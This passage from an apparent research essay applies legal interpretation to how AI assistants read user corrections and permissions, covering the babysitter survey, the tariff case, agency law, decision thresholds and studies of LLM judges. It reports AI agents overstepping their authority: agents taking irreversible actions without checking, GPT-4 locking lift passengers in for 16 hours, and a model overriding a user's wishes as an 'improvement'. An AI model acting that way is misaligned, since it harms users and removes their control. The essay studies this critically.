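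### Telling a change from an exception

Jiang and colleagues treat an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible change in what the user wants. Under this approach, as under the presumption against implied repeal, a single request for bullet points would leave the correction in place. In their social media data, each explicit action, such as a like, counts as one point toward a preference, and each implicit action, such as watching a video to the end, counts as half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, but a short-term interest needs only 3.

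These thresholds are far too high for corrections. A written complaint is much stronger evidence than a like, and nobody should have to complain about bullet points 20 times. But caution about weak signals is sensible. Jiang and colleagues never infer a dislike from a single skipped post, because the person may have been busy. Similarly, a user who leaves the headings in a proposal and sends it without comment may have approved of them or not had time to remove them. An assistant should count silence as a precedent only when it happens repeatedly.

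The benchmark is weaker evidence of how people change their minds than its size suggests. It covers 200 users and more than a million events, but only over 30 days. To protect privacy, each synthetic user's history in the underlying dataset is also drawn from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests. Some apparent changes of mind could therefore come from mixing different people's behaviour.

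It still matters for accumulated corrections because it found that memory systems that repeatedly compress a long history tended to lose material from the middle. If a user complained about bullet points in February, asked for them in summaries in March and complained again in April, the March exception is most at risk of being lost. The assistant would then remember that the user hates bullet points and leave them out of summaries, where the user had asked for them. A dated list of the original corrections takes more space than a compressed history, but it keeps the exceptions and the order in which the user made them.

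## When a broad reading would be costly: clear statements, lenity and an agent's authority

Most mistakes about the email correction are easy to fix. If the model wrongly leaves the headings out of a client proposal, the user can ask for them back. Other corrections can do real damage when a model reads them too broadly. Courts have special rules, mostly substantive canons, for readings with serious consequences.

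### Restrictions and permissions

Suppose the model is editing the proposal and keeps asking whether it may move a comma. The user writes, "You needn't ask me about every small change." This is as ambiguous as the email correction. "Small change" could mean spelling, wording or whole paragraphs, and the remark could cover this proposal or every file the model can open. Unlike the email correction, which restricts the model, this one gives it more freedom.

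Over-extending a permission is usually worse than over-extending a restriction. If a model applies a ban on bullet points too widely, the user can see the result and object. But if it applies "you needn't ask me" too widely, it skips the question that would have alerted the user, who may not find out until it is too late to take back an email or restore a file that had no backup. If the model reads the permission too narrowly, the user only has to answer an unnecessary question.

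The grammar of a correction doesn't show whether it restricts the model or permits it to do more. "Stop asking me before every edit" sounds like a restriction but works as a permission. Some real restrictions are also dangerous. In Cahyono's experiment, a preference for short answers led models to leave out critical information on matters like health and safety. The distinction is therefore a rule of thumb, and the model still has to consider what would happen if it guessed wrong.

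### The babysitter and the amusement park

Under the major questions doctrine, American courts are reluctant to find that Congress has given an agency a power of great economic or political importance unless Congress did so clearly. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Education's statutory power to "waive or modify" rules on student aid didn't include cancelling $430 billion of student debt.

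Justice Barrett agreed, and explained the doctrine with a story about a babysitter. A parent going away for the weekend hands the babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett thought the instruction covered a trip to the local ice cream parlour or cinema, but that a parent who was happy with something as big as the amusement park would have said so more clearly. On this view the doctrine is common sense about language, so textualists can accept it.

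Tobia, Walters and Slocum, in *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (2024), tested whether ordinary people share this intuition. They recruited 500 Americans online and analysed 475 responses. Each person read that a parent had told a babysitter, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend," followed by one of five endings. Participants said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction and rated how reasonable the babysitter's response was, from 1 (completely unreasonable) to 7 (completely reasonable).

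| What the babysitter did | Followed the instruction (%) | Reasonableness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film to watch with the children | 100 | 6.84 |
| Played card games with the children and didn't use the credit card | 51 | 5.83 |
| Took the children to the amusement park and a hotel | 92 | 4.68 |
| Used the card only to rent a film for the babysitter alone | 11 or 15 | 3.32 |
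| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 90 | 3.12 |

(The paper gives two figures for the babysitter's private film.)

Almost everyone thought the amusement park trip followed the instruction, although they rated it much less reasonable than pizza and a film. They thought hiring the alligator was unreasonable, but 90% still said it followed the instruction. Tobia and colleagues conclude that ordinary readers don't limit a broad permission to the most reasonable ways of using it. Some critics had objected that only parents' views should count, so the researchers ran a second study with 445 people. Only 7% of the parents in it thought the trip violated the instruction.

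This is strong evidence against Barrett's claim about language, but it should worry anyone designing an assistant. Users don't want a model to bring home an alligator just because the wording of an instruction allowed it. An action can evidently fit the words of a permission without being one the user would welcome.

Answers in the second study also depended heavily on the question. When asked whether the instruction "authorized" the trip, 85% said yes, but only 57% said an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow it. The question about an ordinary person is probably the closest to the one a model has to answer, though nobody asked whether the parent would have wanted the trip. The stories also made the babysitter look good, since each ended with the children having fun and none mentioned the parent seeing the bill.

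About half of the first group thought that leaving the credit card unused violated the instruction, as did 30% of the second. The wording may partly explain this, because "use this credit card" sounds like an order to spend money, whereas Barrett's parent said only to make sure the kids had fun. In a blog post about the study, Tobia and colleagues suggest that ordinary readers are more suspicious of agents who under-use their authority than of agents who stretch it. So a model that keeps asking about commas is also disregarding the user's instruction, though it does less harm than one that sends the proposal to the client unasked.

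### A reply from the textualists

In *Placing Legal Context in Context*, Squitieri (2024) argues that the survey is beside the point, because textualists have traditionally treated "ordinary meaning" as mainly a legal concept. Their reasonable reader knows that the Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate, and might expect Congress to make the biggest decisions itself. A poll of people who have never thought about this can't refute that expectation. Squitieri admits, though, that Barrett, when she was a law professor, called it an empirical question whether the canons match ordinary usage.

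This reply may have merit in constitutional law, but it doesn't help with corrections. An assistant needs to know what its own user meant, and constitutional structure isn't part of the context in which users write their complaints.

Squitieri also rejects Barrett's version of the doctrine, for a reason more relevant to AI assistants. Presidents take part in lawmaking because they can recommend and veto bills, so on this view the President is more like a second parent than a babysitter. A parent left alone with the children may well take them to an amusement park. An assistant is more like the babysitter, because it has no share in the user's authority over the proposal and can do only what the user allows.

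### The tariff case

The justices argued about the babysitter example again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A 1977 law lets the President respond to foreign emergencies by "regulat[ing]" the "importation" of foreign property, among other measures. President Trump relied on it to impose tariffs on goods from every trading partner. The Court held by six votes to three that the law doesn't authorise tariffs.

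All six justices in the majority agreed that a power to regulate doesn't normally include a power to tax. The government couldn't name any federal statute in which it did. But only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, and The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concluded that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. The opinions are still useful here because they give three different accounts of how the size of a claimed power should affect a reading.

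Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because reading the words in context, with some common sense about how Congress delegates its powers, was enough to reject the tariffs.

Barrett treats the size of the power as part of the context that helps a reader find the most natural meaning. In her view, clues short of an explicit statement can show that Congress granted the power. But she thinks judges shouldn't reject the most natural reading just because they would prefer Congress to make the big decisions.

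Gorsuch would require clear authority for an extraordinary power even when the words, read naturally, seem to include it. In his view, the babysitter did wrong because she was using someone else's authority. The meaning of "fun" can't explain the wrong, since children do have fun on rollercoasters and in hotels. If one parent had said the same words to the other, the trip might have been fine.

Gorsuch supports this with old cases about agents. An agent with the power to sell casks of whiskey couldn't give buyers a warranty against future seizure. The manager of a mine couldn't borrow money on the owner's credit, even in an emergency. In a 1765 case about seizing an author's papers, Lord Camden reportedly said that the law allowing it should be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant".

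The case about the mine is a useful warning for assistants. Suppose the client wants the proposal by midnight and the user has gone to bed, having said only that the model needn't ask about small changes. Sending the proposal isn't a small change, even with a deadline. The user's instruction therefore doesn't cover it, though the model might think the user would surely want it sent. Roberts similarly rejected the argument that courts should read emergency laws more generously.

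The U.S. Supreme Court opinions also suggest what evidence to look for. Roberts thought it telling that no President had used the 1977 law for tariffs in half a century. Similarly, if a user has personally approved every client email for a year, a remark about small changes probably doesn't end that practice. Gorsuch added that Congress needn't use any particular word, and that "tax on imported goods" would have been as good as "tariff". Users don't need a formula either, since "Just send these, I don't need to see them" is clear.

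### Lenity

Under the rule of lenity, courts read a doubtful criminal law in the defendant's favour. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the defendant had transported a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. A federal law punished people for taking stolen motor vehicles across state lines, and defined these as cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane arguably fits this description, but the Supreme Court held that the law didn't cover it. Justice Holmes wrote that people should have fair warning of what the law will punish, in language that ordinary people understand.

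Courts usually apply lenity only to doubts that remain after they have tried everything else. In *Smith*, the case about trading a gun for cocaine, Scalia argued that the meaning of "uses a firearm" was at least debatable, and that this was enough for Smith to win. The majority didn't think the law was ambiguous enough. So lenity is generally weaker than a clear-statement rule, which can defeat the more natural reading.

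To apply lenity to corrections, we have to decide who corresponds to the defendant. It can't be the model, because the model would then resolve every doubt about a restriction in its own favour and go on adding bullet points. Lenity protects the person who would suffer from a broad reading, and when a model over-extends a permission, that person is usually the user. A model should therefore read a doubtful permission narrowly. Lenity doesn't help much with the ban on bullet points, because the user suffers whether the model reads it too broadly or too narrowly.

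### What an agent may reasonably believe

The law of agency governs people who act on someone else's behalf, so it is the closest legal match for an assistant. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the main rules from an influential summary of American law on the subject. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if the agent "reasonably believes", on the basis of what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the agent to do this. (The principal is the person the agent works for.)

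Under Section 2.02, this authority covers what the principal stated or implied, plus acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook, a collection of online teaching materials, illustrates the range with someone asked to repair a set of brakes. Choosing a wrench is at one extreme, opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology is at the other, and ordering parts is in between.

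According to the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Agency 3d*, Barrett quoted section 2.02 in the student-loan case. KRDO, a Colorado news station, reported her example of a grocer who usually keeps 200 apples in stock and tells a clerk to "go to the orchard" for apples. The clerk doesn't have actual authority to buy 1,000. The usual quantity limits an instruction that mentions no limit, and a model can read "small change" the same way. If the user was complaining about questions over commas, commas show roughly what the user meant by "small".

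This test suits assistants because it depends on what the principal has communicated, so a model's judgment that an action would be good for the user isn't enough to justify it. The test also requires the belief to be reasonable, so confidence alone doesn't give a model authority.

Under section 3.09, an agent's authority also lapses when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. Once the client has signed the proposal, even a small change to it could be serious, so the model should go back to asking, although the user never withdrew the permission.

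Section 8.09 requires agents to act only within their actual authority and, separately, to obey the principal's lawful instructions. A model breaches the first duty if it sends the proposal unasked, and the second if it keeps adding bullet points. Simply doing less would keep a model from exceeding its authority, but it could still easily disobey an instruction.

The American Law Institute excerpts don't specify how confident an agent has to be before a belief counts as reasonable. It seems wrong to require the same confidence for moving a comma as for emailing a client.

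### How sure is sure enough

Decision theory gives a simple answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the correction to apply in a new situation. Let $C_{\text{over}}$ be the cost of applying it when the user doesn't want that, and $C_{\text{under}}$ the cost of failing to apply it when the user does. Applying the correction then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{over}}$, and not applying it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{under}}$. The first is smaller when

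$$p > \frac{C_{\text{over}}}{C_{\text{over}} + C_{\text{under}}}$$

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 50/51, or about 0.98, if a wrong extension is fifty times worse.

This might apply to the correction "You needn't ask me about every small change" as follows. If the model extends the correction too little, it asks one unnecessary question. The other consequences are invented for illustration.

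| What the model might do without asking | Cost if the user didn't want it, in unnecessary questions | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Reword a sentence | 1 | 0.50 |
| Delete a section, keeping a copy | 5 | 0.83 |
| Send the proposal to the client | 50 | 0.98 |

A model that was right 98% of the time and sent 50 proposals without asking would make one mistake on average. That mistake would be as bad as asking 50 questions, and the other 49 proposals would have saved 49 questions, so the model would do about as well as if it had asked each time.

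For the email correction, applying it too broadly is usually about as bad as applying it too narrowly. If an unwanted heading in the proposal is about as annoying as a missing one, the model should leave headings out when it thinks the user more likely than not wants that. It can decide this using the methods for reading words, purposes and past decisions, without a special presumption.

The formula also helps explain the disagreement in the tariff case. Kagan thought $p$ was already too low for the threshold to matter. Barrett uses the size of the power as evidence about $p$, since people seldom grant large powers in vague words. Gorsuch in effect raises the threshold. Lord Camden's remark describes a threshold that rises with the power claimed.

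A model can combine Barrett's approach with Gorsuch's. The user probably did not count sending the proposal as a small change, so $p$ is lower. Sending it by mistake would also be harmful, so the threshold is higher. The model should keep these two judgements separate, because the first is about the user's meaning and the second is about consequences.

Another experiment by Tobia and colleagues supports keeping them apart. Participants read about Bob, who is deciding whether to rely on a bank being open on Saturday to make a deposit. When a lot depended on the deposit, 86% said Bob knew the bank would be open, compared with 95% when little depended on it. But the stakes made no detectable difference to whether people found the bank's statement of its opening hours clear. Higher stakes may be a good reason to want more certainty, but they don't seem to make the words less clear to ordinary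 readers.

This also suggests why the babysitter was wrong to go, even if the instruction's words allowed the trip. In the survey, 57% said an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow it. If we use that figure as a crude estimate of the probability that the parent wanted the trip, the babysitter should go only if an unwanted trip would be less than about 1.3 times as bad as missing a wanted one. Most parents would surely mind an unexpected hotel bill, and not knowing where their children were, far more than a weekend of pizza and films.

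The formula's main weakness is that high thresholds require accurate probabilities. The difference between 90% and 98% determines whether the client gets an email, and models may not be able to estimate $p$ that precisely. The models Martínez tested almost always gave the same answer when asked again, even about texts that people disagreed on. If a model used that consistency as its estimate of $p$, the estimate would be far too high for readings that many people reject.

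For the most harmful actions, a clear-statement rule is therefore safer than a calculation. If the user has made only a general remark, the model could refuse to send, delete, publish or pay for anything until the user mentions that kind of action. This would occasionally annoy a user who did mean to include such actions, but they would normally have to answer only one question.

### Developers' rules and what agents do

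AI companies have written similar ideas into their own rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to scrutinise requests that unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful, which is close to the distinction between permissions and restrictions. It also follows the same reasoning as the threshold, without the numbers, in advising special caution just before a destructive action, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

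Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, a model working on a long task should stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers things like acceptable side effects and when to stop for approval. This works well for a large project where somebody defines the job at the start. But a user who says "you needn't ask me about every small change" has agreed to a scope without stating its limits, so the model has to infer them.

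Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, is stricter. It ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail at the task rather than work around the rules. Under a rule like this, saving the user's time could never justify exceeding the model's authority, but the model would still need a way to work out how much authority the user had given it.

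Models often get this wrong in practice. Most of the overbroad notes that Liang and colleagues found were about permissions, and in their simulated tasks even narrower notes seldom stopped agents from taking irreversible actions without checking. The models erred towards more freedom for the agent both when they wrote the notes and when they later decided how to act, which is the more harmful way to err with permissions.

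A developer could therefore enforce the limits outside the model, with a separate checker like the one Zhou and colleagues used. The checker could hold every outgoing email until it found the user's approval for that message or a stored permission that mentions sending. The user who was tired of questions about commas would stop getting them, but would still see the proposal before it went to the client.

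## Telling a model which method of reading to use

A developer who wants a model to read rules by their purpose, or to follow a particular canon, could put that in the prompt. Such an instruction is an interpretive strategy. The most direct test of this idea, by He et al., used a developer's principles rather than users' corrections.

### Five judges and twelve strategies

The principles came from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. The researchers reworded 56 of them as rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models then read real conversations between people and a chatbot and judged, yes or no, whether the chatbot's response complied with each rule.

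To measure disagreement, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of judges that gave the answer $y$. If all five agree, $H$ is 0. If they split 4 to 1,

$$H = -(0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

and if they split 3 to 2, $H$ is about 0.97 bits. The maximum for a yes-or-no question is 1, so a single dissenter already produces a high score.

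Without guidance, the judges often disagreed. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The principle they disagreed on most required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things. It split the judges in 94% of conversations, and its average entropy of 0.81 bits implies that about half the conversations produced a 3 to 2 split.

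Much of this disagreement may be about whether the principle applied at all. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, the response probably won't mention equality. One judge could say that the response complies because it violates nobody's rights, and another that it fails because it doesn't "clearly recognize" them. The judges could not answer that the principle was irrelevant. Each new text likewise raises the question of whether the email correction applies.

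The researchers then took the five principles the judges disagreed about most and tested them on 5,000 conversations, with no guidance and with each of twelve strategies adapted from canons in a handbook by Scalia and Garner. The last column below averages the published results over the five principles.

| Strategy | What it tells the judge | Average disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | | 0.67 |
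| General terms | Apply general words broadly | 0.61 |
| Omitted case | Don't stretch the principle to cases it neither states nor implies | 0.60 |
| Specific over general | Let specific instructions prevail over general ones | 0.60 |
| Broad | Serve the principle's purpose, even against its literal text | 0.59 |
| Grammar-based | Respect the limits set by grammar and sentence structure | 0.59 |
| Narrow | Follow the plain words without guessing at a purpose | 0.58 |
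| Ordinary meaning | Give words their everyday sense unless context makes them technical | 0.58 |
| Consistent usage | Give a repeated term the same meaning throughout | 0.58 |
| Whole principle | Read the principle as an integrated whole | 0.57 |
| Harmonization | Make the parts compatible with each other | 0.57 |
| Negative implication | Treat a list as complete | 0.55 |
| Surplus meaning | Assume that every word adds something | 0.52 |

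Giving no guidance produced the most disagreement on three of the five principles and close to the most on the other two. So telling models how to read seems to help, but the judges still disagreed a lot under every strategy.

The strategy with the lowest average, surplus meaning, is the rule against surplusage. That rule works badly for corrections, so five models that followed it might well agree with each other and all be wrong.

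The experiment may also overstate how much the canons helped. The prompts with a strategy included a warning that many rules contain ambiguities the judges must resolve. The prompt without a strategy lacked this warning, and no prompt gave it alone, so we can't separate its effect from that of the canon. The researchers had also picked the principles that caused the most disagreement under the prompt without guidance, which gave any other prompt a good chance of doing better.

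No strategy worked best for every principle. On a principle about preferring human control, the negative implication strategy reduced disagreement from 0.64 to 0.43 bits, but the broad strategy raised it slightly, to 0.66. Strategies could also create disagreement in conversations where the judges had been unanimous. On a principle about wanting only humanity's benefit, the surplus meaning strategy was the only one that removed more disagreement than it created.

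Results for the equality principle suggest that models also disagree for reasons other than their method of reading. The five models disagreed most about this principle, but when one of them read all the principles under different strategies, its answers varied least on this one. The choice of method therefore probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

### Which way models lean without instructions

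He and colleagues also checked which answer a model gave without guidance in conversations where the narrow and broad strategies had led it to opposite answers. Averaged over all 56 principles, all five models leaned towards the broad reading. The tendency varied between principles, and most of the models leaned towards the narrow reading on one about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism.

The paper includes an extreme example of a model applying a broadly worded rule. GPT-4 was playing a robot that operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. A passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors to keep them safe, and in the printed transcript it still hadn't let them out 16 hours later.

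"Broad" here means reading by purpose, which can narrow a correction's reach, as it does for recipes, so a broad leaning doesn't necessarily explain why models over-extend preferences. Under the narrow strategy, a model adds no background assumptions that the text doesn't clearly state. The user stated no limit on which texts the correction covers, so the model might ban formatting everywhere.

A more detailed comparison fits over-extension better, because the models' answers without guidance often matched the general terms strategy most closely and omitted case least. A model that applies "other formatting" as generally as possible, regardless of whether the user had recipes in mind, will make the mistakes that appear in tests of stored preferences. Omitted case is therefore the obvious strategy to try on corrections. It may not help much by itself, since the stricter prompt in PairPref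 gave models a similar warning and barely changed how most of them wrote.

### Rewriting the rule until readers agree

The second experiment kept the twelve methods of reading fixed and changed the rule. One model judged conversations using each method, which gave the researchers twelve simulated readers. A smaller model then rewrote the rule to make these readers agree.

In one version, the smaller model saw three conversations that had divided the readers and proposed ten new wordings. The researchers kept the wording with the least disagreement and repeated the process until it stopped helping. In the other version, they trained the smaller model with a reward that can be written as

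$$r = (1-\beta)(1-\bar{D}) + \beta(1-E)$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the readers' average disagreement over a set of difficult conversations, and $E$ measures how many characters the rewrite changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, agreement counted for four times as much as staying close to the original wording.

These are the best rewrites that most human checkers thought had kept the original meaning, tested on 5,000 new conversations:

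| Original principle (shortened) | Before (bits) | Rewritten principle (shortened) | After (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | 0.345 | Do not infringe on them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Include nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
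| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

The reductions are much larger than those from the strategies, but the first three rewrites changed a duty into a prohibition. Readers can disagree about whether help with a spreadsheet complies with a duty to oppose torture, since it does nothing to oppose it, but the help obviously complies with a rule against condoning torture. The rewritten rule probably gets more agreement because it requires less.

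Seven people scored how well each rewrite preserved the original meaning, from −1 (significantly changed) to 1 (mostly preserved). The torture rewrite averaged 0.43, so they had some doubts about it. The method without training did far worse. It turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a rule that every response must include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but this rewrite scored −0.86. He et al. noticed that the method sometimes tailored a rule to particular examples.

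The paper concedes that rewriting makes judgments more consistent but "does not guarantee alignment with the rulemaker's intent". This is a serious limitation for corrections, because the aim is to work out what the user intended. Consistency has some value of its own for a developer's principle, since millions of people rely on the same rule and the developer can check a rewrite before using it. But a single user gains very little if five models agree on the wrong format for a proposal.

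### Deciding which principle wins

Even if every reader agreed on what each principle meant, someone would still have to choose between principles that conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare the freedom to make that choice to a judge's discretion. They studied two public datasets in which people had picked the better of two chatbot responses. They used GPT-4o to judge which response did better on each of 21 principles, such as being helpful or rejecting cruelty.

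The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of the pairs. In the rest, they favoured the same response or favoured neither. When the principles agreed, annotators still chose the other response 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that annotators were more likely misreading or ignoring the text.

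Both descriptions seem too harsh. Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it, so the people weren't necessarily trying to follow these 21. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what some principles required, as the researchers acknowledge. When GPT-4o chose between the responses itself, it went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, but it was agreeing with its own earlier judgments.

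The results on priorities are more useful. The researchers ranked the principles by how often each prevailed in a conflict, then measured disagreement between two annotators as the share of pairs of principles they ranked in opposite orders. On the first dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the human annotators disagreed on 36.6% of pairs. Two reward models, which learn from people's choices how to score responses, disagreed with the humans on only 14.3% and 20.5%. But when the researchers used these reward models to train language models, the resulting models still disagreed with the humans on at least 43.9% of pairs. These models are old, but the result shows that a reward model can learn people's priorities without the language model trained on its scores learning them too.

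An interpretive strategy doesn't set these priorities. A model told to read broadly or narrowly would still have to decide whether the user's dislike of lists outweighs the client's convenience in the case of the twelve installation steps. The user's past decisions are better evidence of which matters more.

### A rule in a crowd

An assistant that has worked with someone for a year may hold dozens of corrections, and a model can judge a rule differently when the rule appears among others. Several of the same researchers tested this with newer models in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026). They gave six judge models 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, either one at a time or all together.

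In one conversation, a chatbot told a user that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule about regulated advice, but reported none when given all 57 rules.

This was typical of the full set, where between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules, depending on the judge, got significantly different verdicts. Nearly all the changes were towards leniency, and many of the largest involved rules about style, such as "Be concise and conversational". A correction about bullet points is also a rule about style, so a model may apply it less strictly when it is in a long list of notes. The model could then under-extend the correction even when the memory system retrieves every note correctly.

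Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's overall verdict on a set of rules with its verdicts on the rules checked separately, counting the set as violated if the judge found any one rule violated. The overall and separate verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of that growth occurs because more separate checks create more chances for a false violation. If a judge wrongly found a violation in 2% of separate checks, and these errors were independent, it would find at least one false violation among 57 rules 68% of the time. This doesn't explain the leniency on individual rules, though judges may be too strict when they see a rule alone.

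Telling the judges to go through the rules one by one made three of them more consistent and two less consistent. Training one model to make its overall verdict match its separate verdicts reduced its inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5%. The researchers say they could equally have trained it to make the separate verdicts match the overall one. Training in either direction would make the model more consistent without showing which verdict was right.

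They also rewrote the whole set of rules, again using the twelve strategies. The two best versions, which added explicit priorities and exemptions, made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations consistent, while 4.0% became inconsistent. A store of corrections could use the same kind of rule, for instance that a client's request for a list overrides the user's general dislike of lists.

### Restating a correction with its reach spelled out

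Rewriting could help with corrections if it aimed at the right target. Suppose an assistant reads the email correction under four of the strategies. They would probably give these results:

| New request | General terms | Narrow | Broad | Omitted case | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another email to the client | Plain text | Plain text | Plain text | Plain text | 0 |
| A proposal for the client | Plain text | Plain text | Headings allowed | Headings allowed | 1 |
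| A recipe | Plain text | Plain text | List allowed | List allowed | 1 |

The recipe scores as badly as the proposal, even though almost every user would want a list of ingredients. This is because the score measures how far the methods differ, including those that give silly answers.

One possible rewrite adds "in anything" after "formatting". Another adds "in emails to clients; other texts are unaffected". Either would make the four readings give the same result for all three requests. The first changes fewer characters, so it would score higher under the reward that He and colleagues used, and the assistant would then write recipes as paragraphs.

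A better method would reward a rewrite for predicting what this user accepts and rejects, and use disagreement only to find the unclear cases. It might work like this:

1. Collect texts the user has actually requested, and add some invented requests that resemble the corrected one to different degrees.
2. Apply the correction to each under several strategies, allowing the answers "doesn't apply" and "unclear".
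3. Settle the cases where sensible readings agree or the user's past choices give an answer.
4. Write down the result, and list the remaining cases as undecided.

For the second step, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a useful way to ask. They ask each reader whether a policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A reader who says no to both counts as halfway between. If $\bar{x}$ is the average judgment, from 0 for prohibited to 1 for permitted, the disagreement about that case is

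$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

This measure reaches its maximum of 1 if half the readers say "permitted" and half say "prohibited", or if every reader is undecided. The researchers can tell these cases apart by checking how much the individual answers vary. For the proposal, a split might mean that the readers have different ideas of the user's aim, while general indecision would suggest that the correction doesn't contain enough information.

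Dong and colleagues also found that directly asking a model to rate a policy's ambiguity failed on policies designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were. "No bullet points, headings or other formatting" sounds clear, but an assistant should test it on particular requests before treating it as clear. Simulated readers aren't a perfect substitute for people. Their disagreement correlated substantially with human disagreement, but the researchers checked this only for university policies on speech.

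The restated correction might read:

- **Emails to clients:** plain paragraphs, with no bullet points, headings, bold type or tables unless the client asks for them.
- **Recipes and the user's own lists:** unaffected.
- **Client proposals:** undecided.

The assistant would store this note beside the user's original words, and it should keep the last line even though a tidier rule would leave it out. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that when a model gives one meaning for a contested word like "landscaping", it hides the other readings people were arguing about. If the note said only "No formatting in business writing", a model that read it a month later would remove the headings from the proposal without knowing that anyone had been unsure.

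## Why courts read as they do, and which of their reasons hold for a user who can be asked

An assistant that has marked client proposals as undecided can settle the matter by asking the user, but a court can't ask the people who wrote a statute what they meant. Judges developed their methods for laws whose authors are numerous, out of reach or dead, and many of their reasons for those methods depend on being unable to ask.

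### Reasons that depend on a public law

Manning's concern for legislative compromises makes sense because Congress has many members. Brannon quotes the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's remark that Congress is a "they", not an "it". But the email correction has only one author. Congress also sometimes writes vaguely on purpose, to cover cases it can't foresee or to let a government agency fill in the details. A user who types "other formatting" is rarely doing either.

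Courts also stick to the public meaning of words to give people who could be punished the fair warning that Justice Holmes wanted for them. But nobody risks punishment under a user's correction, and the client who gets the email never sees the correction. If this user means something odd by "formatting", the assistant can follow that meaning without being unfair to anyone.

Courts also need to agree with each other. Hundreds of federal judges apply the same statutes, and two companies with identical facts shouldn't get different results because they sued in different cities. A private correction has far fewer readers. The main risk is that the model will misread notes from an earlier session, and keeping the user's exact words mostly prevents that.

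Another reason is that judges are unelected. Scalia thought it incompatible with democratic theory for them to decide what laws ought to mean. Kolt and colleagues similarly say that the advantages of legal alignment come mainly from the law's public legitimacy. Legitimacy may be a good reason to use legal methods on rules that a company writes for millions of people, but it has little to do with one person's emails, since the user's authority over them doesn't come from an election.

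Finally, courts have to decide. In 1821 the Supreme Court held that it must rule on any case properly before it, however doubtful. In a 2017 hearing, Justice Alito called one statutory provision "gibberish" and asked whether a court could ever say that a provision means nothing. In 1790 France's revolutionary legislature told judges to refer questions back to it whenever they thought a law needed interpreting. Napoleon's Civil Code of 1804 reversed this, and made judges liable to prosecution if they refused to decide because the law was silent or unclear. Referring every doubt to a legislature keeps the parties waiting, whereas an assistant can often get an answer from the user in a few seconds.

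### What still holds

Users still need to predict what a correction will do. Brannon points out that Congress can write clearer laws if it knows how courts will read them. Similarly, a user whose assistant applies every complaint too broadly soon learns to add "just this once". But this works only if the assistant interprets similar corrections in similar ways, and what users have learned may no longer apply once the company switches to a new model.

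The worry that judges will impose their own views also applies to a model, except for the part about elections. Some legal thinkers have defended a freer role for judges. Guido Calabresi argued that courts should have the authority to treat statutes as if they were part of the common law, and Richard Posner wanted judges to consider the practical consequences of each reading. A model could likewise decide that headings would improve the email and that the user can't object to an improvement. This is more dangerous in an assistant than in a court. Judges usually publish their reasons and a higher court can reverse them, but a model can put the headings back without explanation and do the same to everyone else who uses it. Being able to ask the user doesn't solve this, because a model that is confident it knows better won't ask. Textualist limits on what words can mean are therefore still useful.

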